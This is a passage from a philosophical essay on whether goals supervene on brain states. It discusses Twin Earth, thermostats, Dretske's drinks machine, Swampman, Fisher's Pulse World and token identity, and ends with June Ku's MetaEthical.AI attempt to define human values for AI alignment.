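What Oscar wants could change through slow switching, in which a traveller's thoughts come to be about the local liquid. Suppose somebody moves him to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first he still wants H2O and mistakes the local liquid, XYZ, for it. After many years, he wants XYZ when he asks for "water".

Oscar's brain changes over those years too, but suppose a duplicate on Earth has a brain that changes in exactly the same way. The duplicate wants H2O throughout, so the changes in Oscar's brain cannot by themselves explain why his desire changes.

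If "behaviour" means narrow behaviour, Oscar does not strictly refute the claim that goals cannot change without a change in behaviour, because his policy has changed in many small ways. He has learned his neighbours' names, for instance. But his duplicate's policy has changed in the same ways, and what the duplicate wants has not changed. So the claim may be true of Oscar only because people are always learning something. To refute it outright, we would need an agent whose policy ended up the same as it began, such as one that forgot each day's events overnight. It is less clear that years of drinking XYZ could change what such an agent wanted.

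Wide behaviour does not fix Oscar's desire, though it seems more promising because he starts drinking a different liquid as soon as he arrives. His desire changes only years later. Between his second day and his tenth year, he does the same things with the same liquid, and how he would treat any other liquid stays the same.

Now suppose Oscar wakes up on that first morning in the house next to his twin's. Both men drink XYZ from the same well, and both would drink H2O if somebody gave it to them. They would affect the same objects in the same ways in every case, yet Oscar wants H2O and his twin wants XYZ. If Burge is right, goals do not supervene even on wide behaviour, unless it includes the past, in which Oscar drank only H2O. A defender of supervenience can include the past, but then an agent's wide behaviour changes with everything the agent does, because the record gets longer. The claim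 that goals cannot change unless behaviour does is then true but uninteresting.

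## How wiring, function and history could fix a goal

Putnam's and Burge's examples depend on what people's words and concepts refer to. A newt has no words, and perhaps no concepts, but its goals could still depend on its surroundings, either because of how it is connected to them now or because of its past.

### One switch and two appliances

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as it cools and closes a switch below, say, 20 degrees. We can't say what the thermostat is aiming at until we know whether the switch turns on a heater or an air conditioner. Someone made this point in the online discussion of June Ku's talk about MetaEthical.AI, her project for specifying human values precisely enough for an AI system to act on them.

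Suppose one thermostat controls a heater and another controls an air conditioner. Their strips are identical, and each would close its switch at any temperature below 20 degrees and open it above that. The thermostats therefore have the same internal states and the same narrow policy. But when the weather turns cold, the heater warms its room back to 20 degrees and goes off, while the air conditioner makes a cold room colder and stays on.

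According to Okasha, Nagel thought that a goal-directed system has two essential properties, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it stays on course when something disturbs it. The thermostat with the heater has both, since the room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or 15, and returns to 20 after somebody briefly opens a window. With the air conditioner, the same thermostat drives a cold room away from 20 degrees, so if it has a goal at all, it must be a different one.

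Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that we could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to other devices and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose two identical boxes send out a current whenever their input voltage falls below a certain level. One takes its voltage from a thermometer and turns on a boiler. The other takes it from a float and turns on a pump. If the boxes have goals, the first box's goal is a warm room and the second's is a full tank.

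The two boxes are less of a problem than Twin Earth for someone who thinks that behaviour fixes goals. One box heats a room and the other fills a tank, so their wide behaviour differs along with their goals.

### Whether the heater is part of the agent

With thermostats, the goal probably belongs to the whole heating or cooling system, and the switch is only a part of it. One system contains a heater and the other an air conditioner, so they aren't internal duplicates. But the same problem arises for whole systems, because two identical heating systems could have their sensors in the kitchen and their radiators in different rooms. We could count the rooms as part of the system too, but if we include whatever makes a difference to the goal, it becomes trivially true that goals supervene on internal states.

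We can draw an animal's boundary at its skin without first deciding what its goals are. Someone who draws it there can say that two animals with identical brains but different bodies have different goals. This view is still a form of internalism, but it gives up the claim that the brain alone fixes goals.

Counting the heater as part of the thermostat resembles the extended mind, the view on which Otto's notebook contains some of his beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this view from externalism about content. On the extended mind view, some vehicles, the physical or computational things that carry content, are outside the body. Externalism about content concerns what gives vehicles their content, wherever they are. A boiler could help to determine a thermostat's goal without being part of the thermostat, just as the sun helps to make a mark a sunburn without being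 part of the skin.

The two views are logically independent, and people often accept one and reject the other. For example, someone could think that Otto's mind includes his notebook and that an exact copy of Otto and the notebook would want the same things on any planet.

A human brain would be much harder to reuse for another purpose than a thermostat. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat bit by bit. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other things the device could control, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left, though Dennett adds that in principle there are always others. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point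 about computers, that the more complex a logical system is, the fewer consistent interpretations it allows.

### Playing chess or fighting a war

Fodor showed that the problem doesn't go away just because a system is complicated. He imagined a chess program and a war simulation that happen to become identical when translated into the code a computer runs. The computer would go through the same steps whichever program it was running. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes a related case, in which the same chess program either plays against a human or controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. Each lamp corresponds to a square on the board, and its colour depends on the piece there.

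Such cases are possible because a computer's operations don't depend on what its symbols are about. Fodor thought the same was true of minds. Under his "formality condition", which Devitt (1991) quotes in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, mental processes have access only to the non-semantic properties of mental representations. If so, a mind could go through the same steps whether its symbols stood for knights or tanks. Frances Egan argues in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* that computational theories of perception classify mental states by what is inside the subject, but usually give those states wide content. She thinks the theories can do both because the same computational state could have had a different content.

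The chess computer and the war computer share something we could call a goal, since each chooses steps that lead to certain final configurations and avoids steps that lead to others. If both are connected only to a screen, perhaps neither has any other goal, and only the people watching interpret the configurations as chess or war. But if somebody connected one of them to real tanks, it would be odd to say that its goal was only a configuration of symbols.

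*From Maps to Metabolism* sets out the stronger view that it is incoherent to speak of a computational system without reference to purposeful human activity. The examples don't require this, because if everyone died and the tanks kept advancing on the city, the computer controlling them would still differ from one moving chess pieces.

### The room or the sensor

Even when we know what a system is connected to, we may not know whether its goal is proximal (close to its sensors) or distal (further out in the world). Philosophers call this the distality problem. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip warms up and the heater goes off, although the room is freezing. The thermostat has failed if its goal is a warm room, but it has succeeded if its goal is a warm strip.

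The problem also arises for people. The person who raised the thermostat case imagined a superintelligence meeting its first human, a "wirehead", who has a device that stimulates the pleasure centres of his brain. It might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it had first met humans in the environment in which they evolved, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though their brains would be much the same.

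More sensors make the distal interpretation more plausible. Dennett's improved thermostat would not be fooled for long by a candle warming its strip, because its eye would still register people shivering. The two signals have little in common except their connection with the room's temperature. A sceptic could still say that the device aims only at some combination of readings. If it understood how its sensors worked, we could test this by letting it choose between heating the room and tampering with the sensors so that they always registered a warm room. If it heated the room even though tampering was easier, it would be hard to describe it as aiming only at certain readings.

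Ku suggested in the discussion that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system can refer to anything further away only by reasoning about what causes those states. An ordinary thermostat doesn't reason, so on her view it is directed at the strip.

A similar question arises when a behaviour has a chain of effects. Okasha points out that if one result leads to another that helps the animal survive, the earlier result helps it survive too, so which one we call the behaviour's function is partly a matter of convention. He thinks the same is probably true of goals. A heater warms a room, which stops the pipes from freezing, which protects the carpets. Unless something else singles out one of these results, there may be no fact about which one the heating system is directed at.

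### What a system is for

People who install a thermostat do single out a result, since they usually want to warm the room and not the metal strip inside the thermostat. Their intentions also explain why, if an electrician connects a heating thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, we say that he has installed it wrongly and not that it now aims to chill cold rooms. Similarly, if a surgeon crossed the nerves to a fish's tail, so that it swerved away from food instead of towards it, we would say that the fish was trying to reach the food and failing. If its present connections alone fixed its goal, we would have to say that it had started trying to avoid food.

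Dennett tests the role of function with a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. The machine enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. It enters the same state for a well-made slug (a worthless metal disc), which is a mistake because its makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was struck from the same stock as the US quarter, so such machines could not tell the two apart. In its new job of detecting quarter-balboas, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter.

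This can happen without any change inside the machine. Dennett imagines that it has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 before the journey, and asks whether this record of its past would make accepting its first Panamanian coin a mistake. He thinks the answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept them from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, accepting that coin has no meaning until somebody finds a use for the machine.

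Nobody made animals for a purpose, so teleological theories of content appeal to natural selection or learning instead of an owner's intentions. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain that the classical versions use the standard theory of biological function, which bases a trait's function on past selection. On that theory, a trait can fail to perform its function. For example, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. David Papineau applies the idea directly to desires, saying that a desire is satisfied by the result it has the biological purpose of producing. Thirst evolved because it led animals to take in water, so a thirsty animal wants water even if it is trying to drink from a mirage.

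For Ruth Millikan, what a representation stands for depends on how other parts of the organism use it, and on what had to be true in the past for that use to succeed. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including lead pellets. Its ancestors benefited from this only when the thing was food, so Millikan holds that the frog's brain represents food. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system evolved to detect. The history of selection doesn't solve the distality problem by itself, because different theories pick out different parts of that history.

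Fred Dretske gives learning a larger role. On his view, when a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, the state that makes it press is a desire for food because food rewarded the pressing. Two rats with identical brains could therefore want different things if different rewards had trained them. Such a pair is unlikely, because different training normally leaves different traces in the brain.

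Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke agree with Dennett about the drinks machine but disagree with him about people. They think that a machine's states have meaning only because of us, whereas ours have meaning in their own right. Dennett asks us to imagine a man who wants to be alive in 2401 and builds a robot to carry his frozen body around until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, but it does all this for the man's sake. Dennett thinks that we evolved as survival machines for our genes, so our goals are no more "original" than the robot's.

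If Dennett is right, there may be no exact day on which Oscar stops wanting H2O and starts wanting XYZ, just as there may be no exact coin at which the machine starts detecting quarter-balboas. His opponents think there is always a fact about what a person wants, even if nobody can discover it.

### Swampman

Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words and would have no thoughts, because he had never learned anything. On theories that derive goals from selection or learning, Swampman also wants nothing, at least at first. Even when he makes coffee, none of his states has the function of getting him coffee.

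If the lightning had missed, Davidson would have gone home to the same kitchen and used the same pot as Swampman. From that moment on, the two would have the same effects on the same objects in every possible case. If only Davidson wants coffee, then goals do not supervene on wide behaviour from that moment on, as the case of Oscar and his twin sharing a well also showed. Davidson and Swampman also have the same present surroundings, including the house, the friends and the coffee, and differ only in their pasts.

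Many people find it impossible to believe that Swampman doesn't want coffee. If somebody hid it, he would search the cupboards, ask the neighbours and then drive to the shop. Papineau replies that a teleological theory is an empirical theory of what representation is, just as the theory that water is H2O is an empirical theory of what water is. We don't reject the chemistry because XYZ seems like water, he argues, so we shouldn't reject his theory because Swampman seems to have thoughts. But chemists had strong independent evidence that water was H2O. The case for the teleological theory is that it explains how ordinary people and animals can represent things, sometimes wrongly. A rival theory that explained this equally well and allowed Swampman to want coffee would be better.

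Dretske compares Swampman to an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel, assembled by chance when a whirlwind hits a junkyard. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge points to "full" when the tank is full, but Dretske expects us to agree that it doesn't represent the amount of fuel, because nobody made it to do that. This is plausible while the car sits in the junkyard, but less so once somebody is driving it and relying on the needle. Swampman relies on his own internal states from his first step.

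*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers the view that Swampman would have thoughts about the things around him, immediately or very soon. Even people who hold this view would hesitate to credit him with many thoughts if he appeared somewhere without oxygen, where the light was too chaotic for him to learn anything from it. They can therefore think that his present surroundings matter while denying that his past does.

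### Goals and staying alive

Barandiaran and Rama agree with Millikan and Papineau that goals depend on biological norms, but they look for those norms in the organism as it is now. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself. The liver, lungs and veins need the heart to pump blood, and the heart needs them in turn. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it. The animal's ancestry doesn't matter, so Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it starts beating.

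Barandiaran and Rama extend this to behaviour. A habit maintains itself much as a river keeps to its course by cutting a deeper bed as it flows. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a web of habits can depend on one another as the organs of a body do. A goal is a temporary state towards which an agent's behaviour tends, and it organises simpler movements along the way. To pursue a goal, an agent must begin an action in relation to it, adjust to obstacles, and end appropriately, for example by registering success or by giving up when that makes sense. Swampman seems to do all of this when he looks for the coffee. The thermostat does not depend on the room being warm, so it presumably has no goals of its own.

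Barandiaran and Rama also have to explain how an agent can go wrong, and they can't do so by appealing to what evolution selected. They discuss an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in infants. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy under one cloth will often reach for that cloth again after watching someone hide the toy under another. They argue that the infant is making a mistake because its habit of reaching for the first cloth conflicts with its goal of getting the toy.

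Self-maintenance less clearly explains goals that have little to do with staying alive. A smoker's habits may sustain one another while damaging his lungs, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends ends all his habits along with his life. A defender might say that the soldier's goal grew out of the way of life that had sustained him, though that would again make the goal depend on his past.

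On the self-maintenance view, goals depend on more than the brain, because the web of habits includes tools, furniture and other things that support it. Davidson and Swampman can still have the same goals, since they have the same bodies, habits and surroundings.

### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock put more weight on what is outside the agent. They hold that a goal-directed thing is always inside a larger field that guides it. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is in a region where the concentration of sugar rises towards the source. It persists because, if something knocks it off course, it is still in the field and can correct itself. If the sugar were evenly spread, the bacterium would wander.

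The field can't determine the goal by itself, since another species might swim away from the same sugar. It is unclear what field guides a cat that waits at a mousehole for a mouse that never comes. McShea and Babcock could look for a field inside the cat, such as a lasting state of wanting that controls its smaller movements. That field would be outside the movements it guides but inside the cat, and two cats with identical brains could have the same goal wherever they were.

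### Whether a state is a desire at all

Oscar and his twin want different liquids, but both want something. Externalists usually assume that internal duplicates have the same types of attitude, so a desire in one is also a desire in the other. Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, argues that even the type of attitude can depend on an agent's surroundings or history.

Fisher imagines Pulse World, a planet that a spinning star hits with radiation 100 times a second. The pulses would drive a human mad, but the inhabitants have evolved with them, and their brains work properly only when the pulses arrive. Paula, who lives there, is driving along a motorway and is surprised to see her exit so soon. On Earth, Edna is playing the saxophone and afraid of making a mistake. For a moment between two pulses, their brains are exactly alike. The same brain state that will make Edna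 hit the next note might be part of Paula's surprise about the exit.

To show that this is possible, Fisher starts with a single neuron that fires strongly only when both of its inputs are active. A pulse that added stimulation could make it fire when only one input was active. A suitable pulse could change how each neuron worked, and so make the same brain control a completely different body. He claims only that such pulses are conceivable, like XYZ, not that they are physically possible. He also describes a version with silicon circuits, in which radio receivers send the current down one set of paths when there are pulses and another when there are none.

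An internalist might say that Paula has no real thoughts because the pulses keep interfering with her brain. Fisher answers that human brains also need outside support, such as oxygen-rich blood and gravity that isn't too strong. If scientists discovered that our own sun had been sending out pulses we needed in order to think, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever had a thought.

This is a good answer, but the internalist has a better objection. The two brains match for less than a hundredth of a second, and wanting something may take longer than that. Over several seconds, the activity in the two brains differs. Fisher accepts that a fraction of a second of history can distinguish Edna from Paula, but he expects that similar cases would force us to look further back or further away.

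Fisher then asks whether the difference between Edna and Paula lies in their present surroundings or in their past. Suppose somebody removes both brains between two pulses and puts them in identical vats in identical rooms. Fisher thinks moving a brain doesn't change what its owner is thinking until the move affects something inside the brain, a principle he calls mental inertia. If he is right, Edna is still afraid of making a mistake and Paula is still surprised about her exit, even though their brains and surroundings are now the same and only their histories differ.

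Mental inertia also counts against the idea that a person's goals depend on what her brain is currently connected to. A woman who wanted coffee would not stop wanting it the instant a surgeon disconnected her brain. A thermostat's goal does seem to depend on its current connections, since it arguably changes as soon as we disconnect the thermostat from a heater and connect it to an air conditioner.

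Fisher concludes that an agent's history determines which processes in its brain are normal, and therefore which mental states it has. He leaves open how much history that takes. If it takes generations of natural selection, Swampman wants nothing when he goes into the kitchen, but if a few seconds of normal operation are enough, he could already want coffee by then.

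## Whether externalism prevents goals from being reduced to brain states

If externalists are right about Oscar, a scientist could know everything about his brain and still not know which liquid he wanted. This seems to count against the view that having a goal is just being in a certain brain state.

### What the argument rules out

The argument against reducing goals to brain states is short.

1. If having a goal consists in being in a certain brain state, then two people with identical brains have the same goals.
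2. Two people with identical brains can have different goals.
3. Therefore, having a goal does not consist in being in a certain brain state.

The first premise follows from what a reduction is, and the second is the externalist's conclusion about the twins. Suppose a neuroscientist proposes that wanting water is the same thing as having a certain pattern of neural activity, W. Oscar's twin also has W, but he wants XYZ, not water, so wanting water can't be the same thing as having W. A more detailed pattern wouldn't help, because the twin has every pattern that Oscar has.

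According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge thinks externalism refutes every theory that defines such mental states purely by intrinsic facts about the person. These theories include traditional functionalism, which defines a mental state by how it interacts with sensory inputs, bodily movements and other mental states. Oscar and his twin are alike in all of these if we describe the inputs and movements narrowly.

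The argument applies only to goals that could differ between duplicates. If somebody wants the ringing in her ears to stop, perhaps her duplicate would want the same thing on any planet. Externalism gives no reason to think a goal like this can't be reduced to brain states.

Externalism also leaves room for reducing goals to brain states together with their relations to the world. Wanting water might consist in having brain state W after a lifetime of drinking H2O. The twin has W but hasn't spent a lifetime drinking H2O. This account mentions only a brain, a liquid and past contact between them, so a physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical, can accept it. Cynthia Macdonald compares mental states with planets. Something counts as a planet only if it orbits a star, so we couldn't tell that it was a planet by examining it alone, but nobody concludes from this that planets aren't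 physical. Leclerc (2005) reports in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* that Jaegwon Kim suggested that anyone who wants to keep supervenience for thoughts about external objects should enlarge the base to include the relevant parts of the environment.

Adding an agent's surroundings and history to the reduction base is easier than giving the reduction. Someone who has drunk water all their life has also spent that life handling cups, but W is not a desire for cups. A reduction has to specify the relation that makes W about water, without mentioning desires, beliefs or meanings. Teleological theories try to do this by appealing to natural selection and learning. Twin Earth doesn't refute these theories, though they may fail for other reasons.

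### Sunburn and grandfathers

Davidson thought externalism left room for a closer connection between goals and the brain. His view depends on the distinction between types of mental state and tokens, which are particular instances of those types. On a type identity theory, wanting water is the same property as some property of the brain. On a token identity theory, each particular desire for water is identical to some particular brain state or event, but two desires for water might be identical to brain events of quite different kinds. McGinn, in *Mental and Physical Events*, uses Superman to show how particulars can be identical when their properties are not. Superman is Clark Kent, but being a flying man is a different property from being a journalist.

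The argument about W counts against type identity. Davidson agreed, given some further plausible assumptions, but he denied that it counts against token identity. He pointed out that sunburn is still a condition of the skin, even if somebody else has an indistinguishable burn from another cause. Similarly, Oscar's desire could be a state of his brain, even though it is a desire for H2O only because of his past.

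Andrew Woodfield argued that a thought about an external object can't be a brain state, because no brain state presupposes that anything exists outside the brain. Davidson answered that individual states don't presuppose anything, though some descriptions of them do. For example, Davidson's grandfather could have existed without him, but nobody could then have correctly described the man as Davidson's grandfather.

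Leclerc sides with Woodfield. He objects to Davidson's comparison with sunburn because nothing about skin is relational in the way that thoughts are. He adds that the difference isn't just one of description, since nobody can remember a person she has never come across. But nobody can be a grandfather without grandchildren either, and we can still describe a grandfather's body without mentioning them. Leclerc is right that being caused by the sun is very different from being *about* the sun, and the comparison doesn't explain how a brain state could be about anything. But Davidson only needs it to show that something can be inside us even though we classify it by what is outside.

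### Whether a desire could have been for something else

Burge also argues against token identity. Suppose the patient with arthritis wishes it would go away, and this wish is identical to a brain event, *b*. If he had grown up in the other community, *b* could still have happened, but it would not have been a wish about arthritis. Burge assumes that no mental event could have had a different content from the one it has, so the wish could not have occurred without being about arthritis. Since *b* could have, *b* is not the wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Colin McGinn as another philosopher who has argued that externalism refutes token identity.

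David (2002) calls Burge's assumption "content essentialism" and points out that people who conclude from Twin Earth that our mental states are not in our heads need the same assumption. Without it, surroundings might determine what a state is about while the brain alone determined which states a person was in.

Davidson accepted the assumption, and thought it absurd to deny that mental events with different contents are different events. He replied that duplicates differ physically because they are separate objects with different causal histories. This answers the case of Oscar and his twin, who have two brains and therefore two brain events. It is less convincing for Burge's patient, who is one man with one brain in two possible lives. Davidson would have to say that *b* itself could not have happened in the other community, and it's hard to see why the way doctors use a word should prevent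 a particular group of neurons from firing.

*Identity without Supervenience* (Gibbons 1993) gives a better reply, which is to reject the assumption. Two physical objects in different places at the same time must be distinct, but it doesn't follow that either had to be where it is. Similarly, two thoughts with different contents may have to be distinct, although either could have had another content. Gibbons gives the example of a table, which is a table partly because of what its maker intended. An exact copy made as decorative art might not be a table, yet nobody concludes that the table is something other than the wood in front of us.

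The assumption is tempting because it resembles a trivial truth. As David notes, any husband of Mary's must be married to her, but the man himself might have married someone else. Macdonald (1998) draws the same distinction in *Externalism and Norms*. It is obvious that, necessarily, every event with a content has a content, but not that any such event had to have one. She therefore thinks we can consistently be externalists about kinds of mental state and internalists about particular states of those kinds. Bryan Frances has also defended the view that mental states have their contents only contingently.

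Still, the view is hard to believe of particular cases. If a woman has lost her dog and longs to have him back, the view implies that this very longing could have been a longing for a sandwich. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, find such suggestions plainly false, and think that physicalists don't have to accept them. They compare the problem with that of a statue and the clay it is made of. The clay could have existed without being a statue, which is a reason to think that the statue and the clay are two things in one place. Richard Boyd similarly held that physical states constitute mental states without being identical to them. Buchanan and Grzankowski want mental states to be identical to physical things, so they argue that there are more physical things than we usually count. On their account, the woman's longing is a physical thing that is essentially about the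 dog, and it exists alongside a brain state that might have been about anything.

Drai (2003), in *Externalism and identity*, accepts that Burge's cases don't refute token identity but argues that a different thought experiment does. On Drai's view, token identity implies a kind of supervenience that concerns changes within an individual rather than differences between individuals. If this means that nobody's desires can change without a physical change in that person, slow switching suggests how a counterexample might go. But Gibbons could deny that token identity implies this kind of supervenience. A man becomes a grandfather when his daughter gives birth in another town, even if nothing happens to him. If content is as external to a brain state as grandchildren are to a man, the same brain state could begin as a desire for H2O and become a desire for XYZ.

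Token identity is therefore compatible with externalism, but it isn't a reduction of goals. If we learn that Oscar's desire is a particular event in his brain, we still don't know what makes that event a desire for water. Davidson would have accepted this, because he didn't think our everyday psychological concepts could fit into a system of laws like those of physics. A reduction would also have to explain where the desire's content comes from.

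### Separating the wanting from what is wanted

Fodor separated the question of what makes a state a desire instead of a belief or a fear from the question of what makes it a desire for water instead of wine. He answered the first with internal functional roles and the second with an externalist theory of content.

David describes a picture of the mind that makes the division easy to see. Suppose that thinking is like writing sentences inwardly. A person believes that snow is white if she stands in a certain relation to an inner sentence and that sentence means that snow is white. We can treat desires in the same way:

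*S* wants water if and only if *S* stands in relation *D* to some inner sentence, and that sentence means that *S* has water.

The relation *D* could depend only on what the brain does with the sentence, such as using it to choose actions that would make it true. The sentence's meaning could depend on things outside the brain, such as lakes and doctors. Oscar and his twin both stand in *D* to the same inner sentence, so they differ only in what that sentence means.

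This reduces wanting to brain states but doesn't reduce goals to them, because the meaning of the sentence determines which state of affairs the agent is directed at. If Fisher is right about Pulse World, even the reduction of wanting is in doubt, because the same brain state could be fear in one person and surprise in another.

Another option is to extend functional roles beyond the skin, where traditional ones stop, to include things in the world. Ned Block calls these "long arm" roles. The role of Oscar's desire involves seeing, reaching for and drinking water, while the role of his twin's involves doing these things with XYZ. The two desires then have different roles, so a functionalist can accept everything Putnam and Burge said. A thermostat's long-arm role would likewise include the heater or air conditioner it is wired to.

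However, long-arm roles have to include what agents did in the past. If Oscar and his twin want different liquids even on the morning when they share a well, the difference can't come from what they do now, or would do, with the things around them. Including the past is no objection to physicalism, but it makes the account look less like traditional functionalism, on which how a state works matters and how it arose does not.

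David Lewis and Frank Jackson instead treat narrow content as basic and derive wide content from it by adding facts about the surroundings. The reduction then has two stages. First, facts about the brain, including how it would respond to different inputs, fix a goal that the twins share, perhaps to drink the clear liquid they have been drinking all their lives. The surroundings then determine which liquid that is, and only this second stage makes externalism true of the resulting goal.

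If narrow content exists, this is an attractive reply to the argument, because it explains why duplicates differ just where they do. But only the shared goal reduces to brain states. The goal of having H2O reduces to brain states and surroundings together, as on the long-arm view. Appealing to narrow content doesn't answer Burge's argument against token identity either. Gibbons notes that if a brain event has its content because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other brain states, it could also have occurred without those relations. Anyone who thinks a desire must have the content it has then faces the same problem, even if that content is narrow.

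### What wide content explains

Gibbons supports token identity with an argument about causation. Suppose a belief and a desire cause someone's arm to reach for a glass of water. The movement is physical, so if physical events always have sufficient physical causes, some physical event in the body was enough to produce it. Gibbons concludes that the belief and desire are that physical event, since otherwise the movement would have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

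This would make desires causes of action, but it wouldn't follow that what a desire is *for* makes any difference. A letter containing bad news moves the needle on a kitchen scale, but the news is irrelevant, since a blank sheet of the same weight would move it just as far. Similarly, if Oscar's desire is a brain event, perhaps its electrical and chemical properties move his arm, and the fact that it is a desire for H2O makes no difference.

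Stephen Stich turned this worry into the principle that causal explanations of behaviour should appeal only to what is happening here and now inside the body. Wide content depends on what filled the lakes years ago and on how other people use words, so the principle excludes it. According to Davidson, Stich concluded that our ordinary psychology of beliefs and desires is crude and confused and that cognitive science should replace it. Davidson could imagine a science of how people think and act that did without beliefs and desires, but he couldn't imagine what would be interesting about it.

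We do cite relational properties as causes. We say that a mosquito bite made an ankle swell, for example, and a mark is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of wide content, on which wide content gets its causal power from a corresponding internal state. It also raises the obvious worry that this seems to concede the point to Stich. The ankle would have swollen just as much from an identical needle wound with the same saliva in it.

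Fred Dretske answers that wide content helps to explain something else, namely why an internal state came to produce movements of a certain kind. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but the button rings a bell instead of opening the gate because an electrician wired it that way. Dretske calls the wiring a structuring cause. On his view, Oscar's behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state produces the movement of his arm, and the state's content helps to explain why that process came about. Similarly, the food a rat gets for pressing a lever explains why its brain came to make it press.

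In Dretske's answer, surroundings and history help explain why Oscar is the sort of person who reaches for a glass when he is in that state, but not why his arm went up at ten past nine. The answer works best for learned behaviour. A woman who decides for the first time to learn the harp has no history of rewards for playing it, so Dretske would have to build her goal out of older ones that do have a history of rewards.

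Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can explain an effect without producing it. Their example is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule breaks the flask by striking it at a weak point, but we rightly explain the crack by the temperature, because water that hot was almost bound to contain some molecule that would do it. They call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen while the circuits produce them. Wanting the water in the glass could explain Oscar's reaching in a similar way. His brain might have been in any of many slightly different states, and given what he wanted and believed, nearly all of them would have moved his hand to the glass.

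This explains how goals in general can matter to movement, even if neurons alone move the muscles. It is less successful at explaining how *wide* goals, which depend on the agent's surroundings, can matter. If Oscar's wanting H2O ensures that he reaches for the glass, so does his wanting the clear liquid he has always drunk, a goal he shares with his twin. This narrow goal explains the reaching at least as well.

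Timothy Williamson looks at longer stretches of time. Most of what people do takes hours or weeks, and they adjust to the world as they go. He thinks mental states with wide content help us understand how someone's state of mind now connects with what she will do later. The woman who has lost her dog, for example, rings the shelters on Monday, turns down a brown dog that isn't him on Wednesday, and on Saturday drives thirty miles to a farm where somebody has seen him. Her actions share no single pattern of muscle movements, but they are all aimed at finding that particular dog. If he had wandered off in another direction, she would have ended up at another farm.

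An internalist can reply that her narrow goal, together with the facts about where the dog went, would predict the same actions that week. That is true, but adding those facts means using her surroundings to explain what she did. Stich seems to be right about narrow behaviour, since nothing outside Oscar's skin could make his arm move without first affecting something inside. But whether the woman found her dog is a matter of wide behaviour, and his principle gives us no reason to leave the dog out of the explanation.

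### June Ku's attempt at a reduction

Most reductions of goals are sketches, but June Ku wrote hers, MetaEthical.AI, as a computer program. Ku wants to give an AI system an ethical goal that it could work out from facts about human brains, so she has to specify what it is for a brain to have a value. In her introduction to the project, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she assumes unlimited computing power, so the program is a definition that nobody could run.

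The program takes as input a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It interprets each brain in two stages. In the first, it searches for a decision algorithm that describes the brain in terms of preferences and degrees of belief instead of bare causal states, using how the brain would respond to all possible inputs. The algorithm has to match the structure of the brain's causal processes, compress the brain's behaviour as much as possible, and interpret the person charitably, as coherent and rational.

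These requirements are stricter than the ones that allowed Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player to be interpreted as wanting to lose. A planner that produces her moves regardless of the reward would compress her behaviour well, but it probably wouldn't match how her brain works, and it isn't charitable. Even so, the requirements may not always leave a single interpretation. The umbrella robot with one number in its memory has two interpretations that seem equally coherent and rational, and its mechanism fits both.

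The first stage assigns symbols to the brain, and the second assigns meanings to those symbols. The simplest symbols stand for sensory states and refer to their own occurrence. The program builds all other symbols by combining these logically and causally, so a more complex symbol might mean "the cause of this sensory state". Ku (2021), in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, says that if a brain follows the rules of causal inference, we explain its workings and behaviour better by supposing that it is thinking about causes than that it is thinking only about its own sensations.

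In the discussion of Ku's talk, someone used the example of the thermostat to object that desires play their role in interaction with the world and not just inside the skull. Ku answered with intensions, which are roughly functions that give what a term refers to in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning because some other possible world has animals with hearts and no kidneys. On Ku's view, a term's intension, unlike its reference, does not depend on the world, so intensions can explain behaviour through processes in the brain. Explaining behaviour by external reference, she says, might look like "spooky action at a distance".

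Ku's strategy is close to Lewis and Jackson's. If Oscar's symbol means "the liquid that causes these sensations", his twin's symbol has the same intension, but one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. The program can account for this difference because it has a model of the world as well as of the brains. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program translates each person's symbols into what they refer to before it compares people's values. So externalism is no obstacle to Ku's project, as long as we don't describe it as reducing everything people want to brain states alone.

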